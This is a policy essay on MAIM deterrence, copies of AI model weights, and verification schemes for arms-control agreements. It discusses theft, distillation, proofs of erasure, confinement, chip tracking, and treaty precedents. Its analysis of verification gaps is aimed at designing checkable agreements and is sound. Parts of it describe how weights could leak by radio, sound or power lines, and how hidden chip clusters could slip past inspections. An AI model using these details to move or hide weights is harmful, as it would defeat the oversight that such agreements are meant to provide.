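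Surviving copies strengthen this objection in one way, because a state that races and gets attacked still keeps its latest model and a recent checkpoint. But halting and being attacked are less alike than the RAND paper suggests. A state that halts keeps its chips and can use them to serve customers, run its existing models or resume training if the agreement fails, whereas an attack may destroy hardware worth billions of dollars that could take years to replace. The threat is therefore mainly to the data centre, and it is strongest for a state whose economy depends on the same chips it uses for its dangerous project.

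Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be worthwhile even if it fails to stop a state that is set on racing. Milder attacks would show that state how worried its rivals were. The state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and if it rejected inspections and hardened its sites anyway, everyone would know its intentions. Copying weakens the financial effect, since protecting a model with an off-site backup costs almost nothing. It may also reveal less about the state's intentions, because burying a data centre is a conspicuous sign of hostility, while any well-run company would have a backup.

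Their strongest reply is that MAIM is meant to stop a fleet of AIs doing AI research on their own, and such a fleet stops when its chips stop, however many copies of the weights exist. *Superintelligence Strategy* imagines 10,000 copies of an AI that works a hundred times as fast as a human researcher. Even if research as a whole went only ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year. The reply works if the fleet needs an exposed site. But by the earlier estimates, a few hundred to several thousand chips might be enough to run 30,000 agents, and an owner could keep those chips somewhere else. An attack on the exposed site would then mostly destroy chips used for experiments.

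The defence also depends on how fast the research goes. Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to take months or years to reach superintelligence. According to them, Abecassis fears it could take only days or weeks. A rival would then have hardly any time to notice and attack, and a checkpoint saved the night before could already contain most of the gain. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that states could agree on earlier red lines, with more room for error, and enforce them through inspections. This is probably the right response to copying too, because an attack has to come before the dangerous model exists, and the red line has to be early enough to allow that.

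Wildeford and Delaney also question whether anyone would dare to carry out the threat. They point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might risk nuclear war by sabotaging an American project even without missiles. In the payoff example, this raises C, the attacker's loss, while copies lower G, its gain. Together, these changes could leave a rival with a threat that nobody believes. MAIM's defender in the comments calls such threats of all-out retaliation "effective hardening" and considers them plausible but destabilising. An agreement that only banned burying or armouring sites would not prevent them.

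### How stolen weights change the balance

A rival that can't destroy a model may still be able to steal it. MAIM's defender in the comments suggests that theft is arguably a kind of attack on the project, because it narrows the gap between the two states. In the example with a decisive model, B scores −16 by waiting and −18 by attacking a model that A has copied. If B steals the model and has the chips to use it, B's score rises to 0 without either state firing a missile.

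Extra copies help the weights survive a missile attack, but each one is another place to steal them from, so an owner has to weigh the two risks. Theft is a greater risk when a copy runs on a foreign cloud company's servers, and a sealed backup adds less risk than a copy in daily use. Spying by states as part of MAIM adds to the danger. Arnold warns that spying to monitor a rival's progress is hard to separate from stealing the secrets needed to overtake it.

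A stolen copy contains the model as it was on one day, and it becomes outdated like any other surviving copy. But theft combined with an attack could be much more damaging than either alone. If B stole A's day-60 checkpoint and then destroyed A's cluster, B could finish the run in about 30 days on its own intact cluster of the same size, once it had the necessary programs and data. A would need 300 days to finish from the same checkpoint on its reserve, so B would take the lead using the copy that A had kept to protect its work.

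American officials see theft mainly as a danger to the country's lead in AI. In late September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their model weights, and for details of their security. Reuters saw the letters, and its reporter Alper describes them in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. Khanna argued that China could wipe out the American lead with a single click if it stole an advanced model's weights, and that theft by a hostile group outside any government could endanger all of humanity. Alper adds that few cases of stolen weights are known.

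Theft may become more tempting as models become more useful to armed forces and intelligence services. In *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, Lohn (2026) told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in April that China had limited reasons to steal AI until recently, but that leading models were beginning to give a tactical advantage, particularly in cybersecurity. Anthropic's Mythos was not then open to outsiders, so China would have had to steal it to find out what it could do. Lohn also thought AI companies had become more attractive targets because they held lists of thousands of newly discovered software flaws. Those lists would be valuable even to a thief who had no chips to run the model.

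Rivals can also narrow the gap through distillation, without taking any weights. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have documented several named Chinese organisations doing this at scale. It argues that distillation gets around American companies' defences against weight theft. The organisation that trained the resulting model can run it on its own chips, so an attack on the original developer's site would not affect it.

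If theft and distillation keep the gap small, a surviving copy is less likely to be decisive, and rivals have less reason to attack. But Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a nuclear power with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer an outright preventive war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Off-site copies reduce the hope of disruption, and good security removes the hope of theft. A leader with both would protect its model well, but might give its weakest nuclear-armed rival a reason to go to war before the model was finished.

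## Whether copies can be counted, confined or shown to be deleted

The fourth premise of the copying argument is that a rival cannot find or destroy every copy of a model. This is true of models that already exist, because no inspector can rule out a copy made before inspections began. If inspectors watched a new model from the start of its training, they could in principle know where every copy was until the owner expelled the inspectors. They could also track the chips that might run the copies, instead of the copies themselves. That should reveal large uses of a hidden model but would miss small ones.

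### Why nobody can check that a list of copies is complete

An agreement might require each state to declare every copy of its most capable models. Inspectors could check these copies with a hash, a kind of checksum from which nobody can reconstruct the file. The owner would declare the model's hash, and inspectors would watch a computer calculate the hash of each copy they visited. If the two hashes matched, they would know the copy was the declared model without having seen its weights.

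Checking copies against the owner's list can't show whether other copies are missing from it. Inspectors can detect uranium by its radiation and a working data centre by its power use and heat, but a storage drive in a drawer has none of these signs. An encrypted file looks the same whether it contains weights or hospital records. Random checks don't help, because inspectors can sample only the copies that the owner has declared. Baker and colleagues cite the small physical footprint of stored data as a reason to base verification on chips instead.

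A single credible witness among the staff could expose an undeclared copy. Scher and Thiergart propose asylum for whistleblowers and interviews with AI personnel in neutral places, and think states could arrange both in under a year. But making a copy takes very few people, so a lack of witnesses is weak evidence that no copy exists. Rivals might also notice a hidden model's effects on a state's economy or armed forces, though Scher and Thiergart warn that two important uses, AI development and cyber operations, may be hard to detect this way.

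A register of models is more realistic than a register of copies. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's 2026 working draft for MIRI, suggests that developers give an independent body the hash of every checkpoint. If inspectors later found a model running somewhere, they could tell whether its owner had declared it, but not how many copies there were.

### What a proof of erasure establishes

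An owner who promised to delete a model could prove that a particular machine no longer held it, using what cryptographers call a proof of secure erasure. Inspectors who know how much memory and storage the machine has fill all of it with random data, which nobody can compress. They then ask for pieces of the data from randomly chosen positions. If the machine still held anything else, it would not have had room for all the random data, and some pieces would be missing.

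A verifier can detect something as large as a model with relatively few requests. A rack of 72 GB200 chips has 13.4 terabytes of fast memory. If Mistral Large 4 still took up 1.05 terabytes of it, 7.8 per cent of the random data meant to fill that memory would be missing, and a hundred requests for randomly chosen pieces of the data would reveal a gap 99.97 per cent of the time.

Inspectors also have to be sure that the replies come from the machine they are testing. They can check this by timing the replies, since a server reads its own memory in roughly a tenth of a microsecond and takes one or two microseconds longer to fetch data from a neighbour. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has yet shown that this test works over a data centre's network, so for now inspectors would probably have to unplug the cables. Cankaya expects wiping the fast memory of a group of servers to take tens of minutes,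 and wiping their built-in drives to take hours.

A proof of deletion covers only one machine at one moment. An owner could prove that every rack in a data centre was empty, then reload the model the same afternoon from a copy stored elsewhere.

Inspectors can be sure that wiping machines has deleted a model only if they know every device that has ever held its weights. That requires an unbroken record from training onwards, like the continuity of knowledge that the IAEA lost in Iran. Barnett concluded that without such a record, even an honest owner may be unable to prove the deletion.

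### Confining a model from the start of training

Scher and Thiergart suggest a way to create that record, starting from the problem of monitoring inference. To confirm that a state never uses a model for a forbidden purpose, inspectors have to know about every running instance, because the forbidden work could be happening on one they have missed. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose keeping the weights, during both training and deployment, in a few places that inspectors watch closely, perhaps the data centre where the developer trained the model and a few others. In the heading of their passage on securing weights, they warn that this may be "the only chance to monitor inference".

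Monitoring has to begin before anyone makes an unmonitored copy, because afterwards even perfect security around the remaining copies would not show where else the model was running. Inspectors would have to be in place before any checkpoint was worth copying, and the owner could send nightly backups only to vaults that the inspectors also monitored. The proposal comes too late for models that companies already serve from cloud data centres in several countries.

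A model's size makes it easier to confine, because a terabyte is a lot of data to leak. Signals can escape from a building as radio waves, as sound or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks defenders have a much better chance of holding such leaks below kilobits per second than of stopping them. At one kilobit a second, Mistral Large 4 would take 266 years to leak. The model's ordinary output can carry far more data, so inspectors would also have to check it by rerunning a sample of requests and comparing the results with what left the site.

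Stopping the owner from copying the weights is harder than preventing a leak. A company can lift its own limits on outgoing data, so Scher and Thiergart want security that foreign inspectors can verify and that works against insiders, including the country that operates the data centre. They estimate that this would take one to five years to develop. Even then, a government could order the inspectors out and copy the weights in the minutes or hours calculated earlier. Confinement cannot prevent such an open breakout, but it would let the rival know that one had begun and that no copy had escaped before then.

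Cankaya argues that verification doesn't have to make cheating impossible. A state that wants to stay in an agreement has to keep its cheating secret, so a good chance of being caught will deter it. This works better for chips than for weights. If inspectors catch a state diverting chips, its rivals may have months to respond before the chips have done much, but a copy of the weights already exists by the time inspectors discover the copying.

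RAND has done the most detailed work on preventing the theft of model weights. It defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop, from amateurs at level 1 to the most capable states' most important operations at level 5. Scher and Thiergart quote its description of a level 5 attack, which involves up to about 1,000 people working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) outlines a level 5 site for running trained models. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and connects them with data diodes, which are links that physically let data through in only one direction. Engineers would keep the most sensitive components simple enough to prove mathematically that they behave as specified. Operators would have to accept limited connections, fixed software and tight restrictions on who could enter.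 RAND therefore recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use. RAND believes states could build such sites now with proven technology.

These sites would make it much harder for a rival or a criminal group to obtain a confined model, so inspectors could concentrate on the owner. But the design covers only inference, and a model that spent months training somewhere less secure may have leaked before it arrived. The design also protects the model for its owner, whereas the other side in an arms-control agreement would need to know that the owner had not removed a data diode or added a cable.

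### Weights that run only on approved chips

Even if nobody can stop an owner from copying model weights, engineers might be able to make the copies useless on most hardware. Scher and Thiergart describe a scheme in which every approved chip has a private key, a secret number that never leaves the chip, and a matching public key that anyone may know. The owner encrypts the weights with the public keys of the chips that will run them. Only those chips can decrypt a copy, so inspectors who can locate the chips know where the model can run.

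This measure would weaken the third premise of the copying argument, that the owner can use the copy elsewhere. Like confinement, the measure has to begin during training, because one unencrypted copy would defeat it.

The hardest political question is who controls the keys. Ideally, each chip would generate its own private key and nobody would see it. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that chips could protect their keys from a physical attack without substantial hardening, and the owner has the chips in its own building. One extracted key could unlock every copy encrypted for that chip.

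The parties would also have to agree on who could add chips to the approved list. If the owner decided alone, the scheme would not restrain it. If the rival could refuse or withdraw approval, it could switch off the owner's model in a crisis. Baker and colleagues describe a compromise for a related scheme in which chips need regular licences to keep working. A few of the owner's chips issue the licences, and the verifier monitors all communication with them, so it sees every approval but cannot block one. The same arrangement might work for decryption.

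Present chips are probably not secure enough to count or confine copies of model weights, or to show that copies have been deleted. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in the relevant security technologies from Intel and AMD. Engineers usually can't repair a flaw in the hardware itself after manufacture, so fixing one could mean replacing the chips. Replacing four million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Cankaya advises researchers to put much less effort into chips that two rival states could both trust. He writes that arms-control specialists have worked on mutually trusted electronics for three decades and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

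Scher and Thiergart also mention a more speculative option, dividing the model. A small but essential part, such as one layer of the network, would run only in a monitored data centre, and the rest could run anywhere. Every use of the model would then pass through the monitored site. This could suit an exposure agreement, because the owner could protect most of its chips while leaving its rival one small target whose loss would stop the model everywhere. But it would fail if the owner had kept a copy of the essential part or could train a replacement, and an owner that had trained the whole model would be well placed to do either.

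### Counting chips instead of copies

A hidden copy of a model has no effect until somebody runs it, so inspectors could try to account for all the chips that could run it. Baker and colleagues base their whole system on this idea. Owners declare their large computing clusters and what they use them for. Verifiers then check that the declarations are true and the work is permitted, that the declared clusters are doing nothing else, and that there are no undeclared clusters. A cheat will exploit the weakest of these checks, so the whole system is only about as reliable as that check.

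The paper describes six largely independent layers of verification. In principle, a full version of any one of them could perform all the checks. They differ in how well they would detect small-scale use of a frontier model.

| Layer | How it works | Would it reveal a small use of a copied model? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep signed records of the models and data they process | Possibly, on chips with secure versions of these features |
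| Network taps | Separate devices record samples of the data that passes between chips | Possibly, on chips with taps |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show how much work the chips are doing, for comparison with the declared work | Probably not, because a small use falls within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Probably not, because few people need to know |
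| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Probably not, for the same reason |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted communications and hacking | Probably not, for the same reason |

The three layers that rely on people are the closest to ready. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the other layers until research advances considerably.

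A small measurement error can hide a lot of inference at a large site. If sensors at a data centre with 100,000 chips were accurate to 1 per cent, they could miss the work of 1,000 chips. A thousand GB200s would be more than enough to run 30,000 agents with medium-length inputs.

Cankaya's design would be more precise. Taps on the cables that connect a group of servers to the outside hash everything that passes and send only the hashes to the verifier, while the owner stores the data. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the owner has to feed the matching data into computers inside the site, which rerun the work and report whether the agreement allows it. If 3,000 checks find no false records, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that at most 0.1 per cent of the records are false. At the same data centre, 0.1 per cent is roughly the work of 100 chips, which would be enough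 to run a planning staff or a small cyber operation, but not 30,000 agents.

The design is still a draft, and some of its parts don't exist yet. It also covers only sites that owners have declared, so inspectors would need another way to find hidden clusters of any size.

Looking for data centres is unlikely to be enough. Scher and Thiergart think a state that already had the chips could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 of them. That many H100s need about six megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and around 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity of more than ten megawatts. An H100 reads its memory at about two-fifths of the speed of a GB200, so the cluster would generate text about as fast as 2,100 GB200s. It could run 30,000 agents three times over with medium-length inputs, but not with inputs as long as a novel.

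Tracking chips from the factory is more promising because, according to Scher and Thiergart, fewer than 20 plants make advanced ones. Baker and colleagues propose checking the location and owner of randomly chosen chips from manufacture until destruction. The table shows how many checks this might take. It assumes that inspectors have a complete register of the 3.46 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, and that they can tell a chip is missing when they ask to see it.

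| Chips diverted to a hidden site | What a copied model could do there | Checks needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding one missing |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Serve a small team | 1.1 million |
| 648 | Run 30,000 agents with medium-length inputs | 16,000 |
| 7,272 | Run 30,000 agents with long inputs | 1,400 |
| 120,000 | Train a new frontier model across 24 sites | 85 |

Inspectors could realistically make 1,400 checks, perhaps as many as 16,000, but to find a single missing server they would have to check almost a third of all the chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that owners of small numbers of chips might be exempt, which would put such a server outside the system.

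Counting chips would work less well in practice, because owners lose track of them through breakage, resale and bad paperwork. If owners lost track of one chip in 500, about as many chips would go missing innocently as a hidden site would use to run 30,000 agents with long inputs. Inspectors would then have to investigate each missing chip instead of treating it as proof of cheating. They would also need an inventory of the chips sold before tracking began.

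Cheating also becomes harder to detect over time, because the number of checks needed to find a site of a given size grows with the total stock of chips. Baker and colleagues accept that verification cannot keep a given capability out of reach indefinitely. They see its role as overseeing the most advanced systems so that others have time to prepare defences.

### Security that looks like hardening

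Measures to keep weights inside a site could look to a rival like preparations for a secret project. They might include a guarded building, radio shielding, filtered power lines and very few outside connections. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think security strong enough to stop a superpower is implausible, and that a state would escalate tensions by attempting it.

RAND's design suggests that level 5 security may be plausible, at least for inference at a small site with fixed software. A training site is harder to secure because it has far more equipment and staff, and its software changes constantly. The worry about escalation is easier to understand, because a level 5 site would shut out the spies and saboteurs on whom the lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder depend. A rival that could no longer see what a project was doing might assume the worst.

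But a site can be secure against theft and still be open to attack. An exposure agreement could permit access controls, radio shielding and one-way links while forbidding burial, blast-proof walls and air defences, though the parties would have to draw that line carefully. Baker and colleagues observe that an adversary could use declarations of data centres to choose military targets, and suggest deterrence and shielding as protection. An exposure agreement would rule out shielding a large site against bombs. Scher and Thiergart's advice fits such an agreement better. They would keep AI data centres away from sensitive military bases and from computers that do other work, to make monitoring and enforcement easier.

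Inspections could replace some of what the rival lost when it could no longer spy. Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe responses to ambiguous findings. A verifier could ask for clarification, investigate, demand more intrusive checks or call for a temporary pause. These could be the milder steps in a new escalation ladder, though each works only if the owner cooperates.

If a model is confined to two or three exposed sites, a rival can destroy it. That restores the first premise of the copying argument, but also the incentive for evenly matched states to attack first, which copies reduce.

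### What inspectors might learn

Inspectors from a rival state would work next to the files that their own government most wants to steal. The simplest precaution Scher and Thiergart propose is to have inspectors who see sensitive code live on site for a while, with limited contact with home. When AI is advancing quickly, what they learned may be out of date within months or a couple of years.

Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem, because they had to confirm that an object was a warhead without learning its design. One solution, CIVET, analysed readings from the object on simple hardware that both sides could examine, and gave the inspectors only a yes or a no.

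Cankaya proposes a comparable arrangement for AI. The computers that rerun the owner's work would stand in an isolated room inside the site. They would form at least three sets, one trusted by the owner, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All sets would receive the same data, and no result would leave the room unless every set produced it. The owner would see everything that the verifier received.

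Small leaks would remain possible, because a machine could be rigged to give a wrong answer, and the resulting disagreement would convey one bit of information. The parties would therefore have to agree on how many faults to tolerate before investigating.

How much leakage is acceptable depends on who receives it. A leak of a few kilobits a second to the owner would be too slow to carry away a model. Cankaya allows almost no leakage to the verifier, because even a few bits, though useless as a fragment of the weights, could reveal something the inspectors had no right to ask about. A state that served its model from thirty data centres might need thirty of these rooms, and secrets might escape from each one. If it confined the model to two or three sites, it would have only two or three rooms to guard.

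## Whether an agreement should cover weights

Inspectors can track chips fairly well but can hardly track copies of a file, so the drafters of an agreement to keep training sites exposed have to decide whether to mention weights at all. A rule that nobody can check may do more harm than good, but without one, each state may lawfully move its best model out of reach on the day it signs.

### Five designs

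The simplest design limits only sites. The parties promise not to bury, armour or hide large AI sites, but may copy, store and run their models as they like. Violations would be tunnels, blast-proof roofs or air-defence batteries, most of which satellites can photograph. The state with the best finished model gains most, because it can protect that model while its rival's next training run stays open to attack. The four other designs keep these limits on sites and add one rule each.

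A declaration rule requires each state to list its models above an agreed level and the places that hold their weights. A state would violate the rule by keeping a copy at an unlisted place or leaving a model off the list. The rule places no other limits on existing models. Because companies load and remove running instances all day, the list would have to name data centres instead of individual copies. A state that knows little about its rival's projects gains most from an exchange of lists. The state with the better model runs the greater risk, because thieves could use its list to locate the weights.

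A confinement rule keeps the weights of future models above a threshold at a few monitored places from the start of training. Violations would include an unexplained transfer, locking inspectors out and running a confined model elsewhere. Existing models are exempt because copies could already be anywhere. The exemption favours whoever has a strong model when the agreement begins, but the rule burdens leading developers heavily afterwards because they could not serve a confined model from data centres worldwide.

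The threshold for confinement would probably have to be an amount of computing, although the parties care about what a model can do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI with a commentary, sets its limits in computing because nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. A computing threshold also needs a rule for old models that their owners improve. Otherwise, developers could start every new model as an update to an exempt one. The draft counts any training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training, which has a lower computing limit.

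A chip limit lets each party keep any number of copies of an existing model but caps the number of chips it may use to run models outside monitored sites. A violation would be an undeclared cluster, chips missing from a register, or chips used for work their owner did not declare. Equal caps burden a state with few chips less, because it has fewer to hide. They also favour the state with the more efficient models, because it gets more work out of each chip.

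A release ban forbids only the publication of dangerous weights. A violation is easy to see because the file is on the internet, though it may be hard to tell whether the owner, a disloyal employee or a thief put it there. The ban comes too late for weights that are already public. It also does not affect closed models, so a state can still copy its own secret model wherever it wants. Both states gain some protection from terrorists and criminals, and companies that sell access to closed models face somewhat less competition from free ones. The ban hurts developers that publish their weights, such as Moonshot AI and Mistral AI, and the countries that rely on their models.

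### The case for leaving weights out

A ban on copying weights restrains only a state that intends to comply. That state gives up its hidden reserve, while a state that cheats keeps one at almost no risk. Each side knows this, so each may keep a copy just in case. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang make a similar argument against a moratorium on AI development in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They call a treaty without verification "toothless", because each side would fear the other's secret work and continue its own.

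The second danger is false accusations. Suppose a state finds its rival using a model that behaves much like one the rival has declared and confined. The model in use might be a forbidden copy, a smaller model distilled from the original, or a separate model trained on similar data. Comparing hashes would not settle the question, because changing a single weight changes the file's hash.

Some invented numbers show how often such suspicions could be wrong. An intelligence agency thinks there is one chance in ten that its rival keeps a forbidden copy. If the rival does, the agency will notice suspicious signs half the time. If the rival does not, the agency will still notice such signs one time in ten. When the signs appear, the chance that the rival is cheating is

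0.1 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 36 per cent

Nearly two-thirds of the accusations would be false, and the accused state could not clear itself because it cannot prove that no copy exists.

These quarrels could also destroy the limits on sites, even though satellites can check those limits. A state that believes its rival has cheated over weights may stop admitting inspectors or start building sites underground. Legislators who dislike the agreement would have an easy reason to reject it, since one of its main promises would be impossible to verify.

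Past agreements have left out activities that negotiators could not check. As Scher and colleagues note, the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because they were difficult to detect. Its parties largely stopped testing nuclear weapons in the open air, but the United States and the Soviet Union kept testing underground for decades. An exposure agreement without terms on weights could similarly push states towards hidden copies.

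Defenders of a weights rule can reply that it doesn't have to be in the same document as the limits on sites. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty and a separate agreement on offensive missiles on the same day in May 1972. The missile agreement expired in 1977, but the ABM Treaty lasted another 25 years. Scher and colleagues also expect the contents of their draft to be split among several agreements in practice. Separate documents would protect the site limits if the weights rule collapsed legally. They would help less if a government felt cheated over weights, because it might not care which document the other side had broken.

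### The case for covering them

Without a rule on weights, a state could sign an agreement, send a copy of its best model to a mountain vault the same day, and remain in full compliance, even though this step does the most to weaken the agreement. Its rival could protest but could not call the move a violation. Other governments would have less reason to support sanctions, and the model owner's lawyers would have no grounds to advise against the move.

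A ban on hidden copies of weights lets the parties act on any copy they happen to discover, even if nobody can verify compliance. They don't have to argue about whether the copy is hostile, because they have already agreed that it is forbidden. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement takes the same approach to training. The parties would assume that anyone who develops AI beyond the agreement's limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove what the developer intended.

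A rule on weights also changes the position of employees. Without one, a backup is lawful, and an engineer who tells foreign inspectors about it is giving away a secret. If the backup breaches a treaty that the engineer's own country has ratified, the engineer is reporting a violation, and whistleblower laws may offer protection. Scher and colleagues propose such protection, along with incentives, for people who report hidden chips. Negotiators could extend both to people who report hidden weights.

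The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is an example of an important ban with no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a large secret weapons programme. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain and described what he knew. Britain and the United States pressed Moscow about it, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the programme had existed. The convention gave the two governments a clear breach to complain about, but by the time Pasechnik defected, the Soviet Union had been cheating for well over a decade, far longer than a hidden AI model is likely to stay valuable.

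Opponents of a weights rule can also point out that discovering a hidden model would accomplish less than discovering the Soviet programme did. Russia could close laboratories and let foreigners visit them. A state caught with a hidden model could hand over one copy, but its rival would still suspect it had others. The rival could punish the owner, hide a copy of its own model or attack, but it could not restore the situation that existed before the model was hidden. In a crisis the rule might even make war more likely, because a government that wanted to bomb a data centre could claim to be enforcing a treaty, on evidence that nobody else could check.

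The value of covering weights depends largely on which act the rule forbids. A ban on storing backups would mostly lead to accusations. Running the weights at a buried site, or having an ally run them for the owner, takes more people and leaves more evidence than storing a copy. A rule that banned only those two acts would keep most of the benefits of covering weights, and honest states would be less likely to look guilty.

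### SALT I and the choice of what to count

The Interim Agreement of 1972, which covered offensive missiles, came out of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). Its first article barred both sides from starting to build more fixed land-based launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles after 1 July 1972. Other terms and a protocol capped missile launchers on submarines at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union. The two sides relied on "national technical means", chiefly satellites, for verification and promised not to deliberately hide things from them.

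The agreement did not limit the missiles themselves. A land-based launcher was a large concrete silo that took months to build, so a satellite could photograph the work, while a missile could be stored in any large shed. The negotiators accepted that each side might have spare missiles, because a missile without a launcher would be of little use at the start of a war.

A chip limit follows the same reasoning, with chips in place of launchers and weights in place of missiles. It would also share the main weakness of SALT I, which let the parties improve what they put on each launcher. Both sides fitted their missiles with several warheads each, so warhead numbers rose sharply while launchers stayed within the limits. AI developers already get more out of each chip in comparable ways. For example, the helper model that LMSYS trained for Kimi K3 made a single stream of output almost four times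 as fast. A fixed cap on chips would therefore allow more work every year, and the parties would have to keep lowering it.

Chips are also harder to count than silos. A silo has one purpose and cannot move, but a chip that serves customers today can run a military model tomorrow, in the same building or another one. Verifying a chip limit would therefore require registers and inspections, whereas photographs were enough for SALT I.

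The SALT II treaty of 1979, which the United States never ratified, barred the parties from storing more missiles at launch sites than normal operations required and from developing systems to reload launchers quickly. It allowed spare missiles elsewhere. An AI agreement could similarly let owners keep copies of the weights anywhere except in a protected building with idle chips that could run them.

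### Smallpox virus after its genome was published

Declaration rules have a precedent in smallpox. After the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, laboratories destroyed their samples or handed them over until only two official stocks remained, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union. Governments then discussed destroying those as well. One plan was to record the virus's genome first so that scientists could still study the sequence afterward.

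By 1994 researchers had published complete sequences of the smallpox virus, which gave both sides of the debate over destroying the remaining stocks a new argument. Supporters of destruction could argue that science no longer needed the stocks, while opponents could argue that destroying them would no longer remove the danger, because somebody might one day rebuild the virus from the published sequence. In 1996 the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, set 30 June 1999 as the date for destruction, but in 1999 it postponed the date, and it has kept putting off the decision since. Rebuilding the virus came to seem more plausible in 2018, when a Canadian team reported that it had built horsepox, a related virus, from DNA it had ordered commercially.

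The official count of two stocks also turned out to be incomplete. In 2014 staff clearing out a storage room at the US National Institutes of Health found six forgotten vials of smallpox virus, apparently from the 1950s. The United States had unknowingly made a false declaration for decades. AI companies make far more copies of their models than laboratories made of smallpox, so honest mistakes would probably be common under a declaration rule. The parties could allow late corrections without penalty, though a cheat who feared discovery could also use them.

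Once a virus's genome is published or a model's weights are copied, destroying the declared original no longer guarantees that the capability is gone. Governments and scientists have therefore also tried to control the steps between a genome sequence and a living virus. Under WHO rules, only the two official laboratories may hold DNA covering more than a fifth of the smallpox genome. Companies that sell DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, a practice that *Superintelligence Strategy* cites as an example for AI developers to follow. The closest equivalent for weights is a limit on chips, which are needed to run the model. The comparison understates the problem in one respect, because rebuilding a virus takes rare laboratory skills, while the software for running a large model is free.

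### The American licence for exporting weights

The nearest thing to a legal limit on moving weights was a US export control, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025. It would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, if they were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it exempted published weights. In May, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the framework, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it, so the control was never tested in practice.

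A breach of the control would have been an unlicensed transfer by a company, and the company's government could have demanded its records and punished it. An arms-control agreement also has to restrain the government, which can always grant itself a licence. The control exempted published weights, so an owner could have escaped it altogether by releasing its model to everyone. A confinement rule with the same exemption would also need a ban on releasing weights.

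The latest American restrictions concern chips. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule that tightened scrutiny of processor exports to several countries and restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips and servers, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Remote access matters for copied models because an owner can run its weights on chips rented abroad without importing any hardware.

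This is a limit that one state imposes on another's chips without limiting its own. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. A negotiated limit would probably have to bind both sides, and Chinese negotiators might suspect that any cap was meant to make the American lead in chips permanent.

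### What current proposals do about existing models

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose something close to a release ban. They want states to cooperate in keeping the weights of potentially catastrophic models away from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, much as they cooperate over uranium. They describe as neither credible nor coherent, as a position on national security, the view that AI helps defenders more than attackers and that American developers can therefore safely keep publishing the weights of advanced models. They rely on the threat of sabotage to deter superpowers, so their proposal would not stop a superpower from copying its own model to a safe place.

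The MIRI draft has detailed terms for existing models and mostly permits their use. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require inspectors from both the United States and China to approve any training run above 10²². Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the upper limit by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using them because many have published weights, which nobody can recall. The draft also allows continued use of closed models, although that reason doesn't apply to them.

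The draft does restrict further training of these old models, capping each run at 10²³ operations, but that still allows useful changes. Specialising a model in military logistics, as in the earlier example, takes 6 × 10²¹ operations, which is too few to need approval. Distilling a large model into one with 8 billion parameters takes 4.8 × 10²¹. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would finish the distillation in about three and a half days.

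The draft would let a party keep at most 16 H100s, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, together without monitoring. Within 120 days, each party would have to move every larger cluster into declared facilities or declare its existing site. The limit applies to memory as well as speed, and 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes. The eight-bit version of Mistral Large 4 would fit with about 230 gigabytes to spare, enough to handle around 820 short requests at once. So although the chip limit is strict, a hidden copy of the model could still serve a planning staff without breaking it.

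The draft treaty has few rules about weight files. Inspectors may not take storage devices or data out of a training site, which guards against theft by inspectors but not against copying by the owner. The treaty's technical body may ask for checkpoints of any monitored run, including the finished model. These requests would create extra copies that need protection.

Scher and colleagues concentrate on training because checking whether anyone is creating a new model is much easier than checking that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. They accepted this gap because, as of August 2025, no existing model was obviously capable of advancing the creation of superintelligence much through inference alone. If such a model did exist, they write, governments would have to control inference as well as training, with more invasive checks. Such a model may now be close. A year later, Anthropic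 rated Claude as leading about a quarter of its AI research and development. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, notes that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect such work to be fully automated by 2028.

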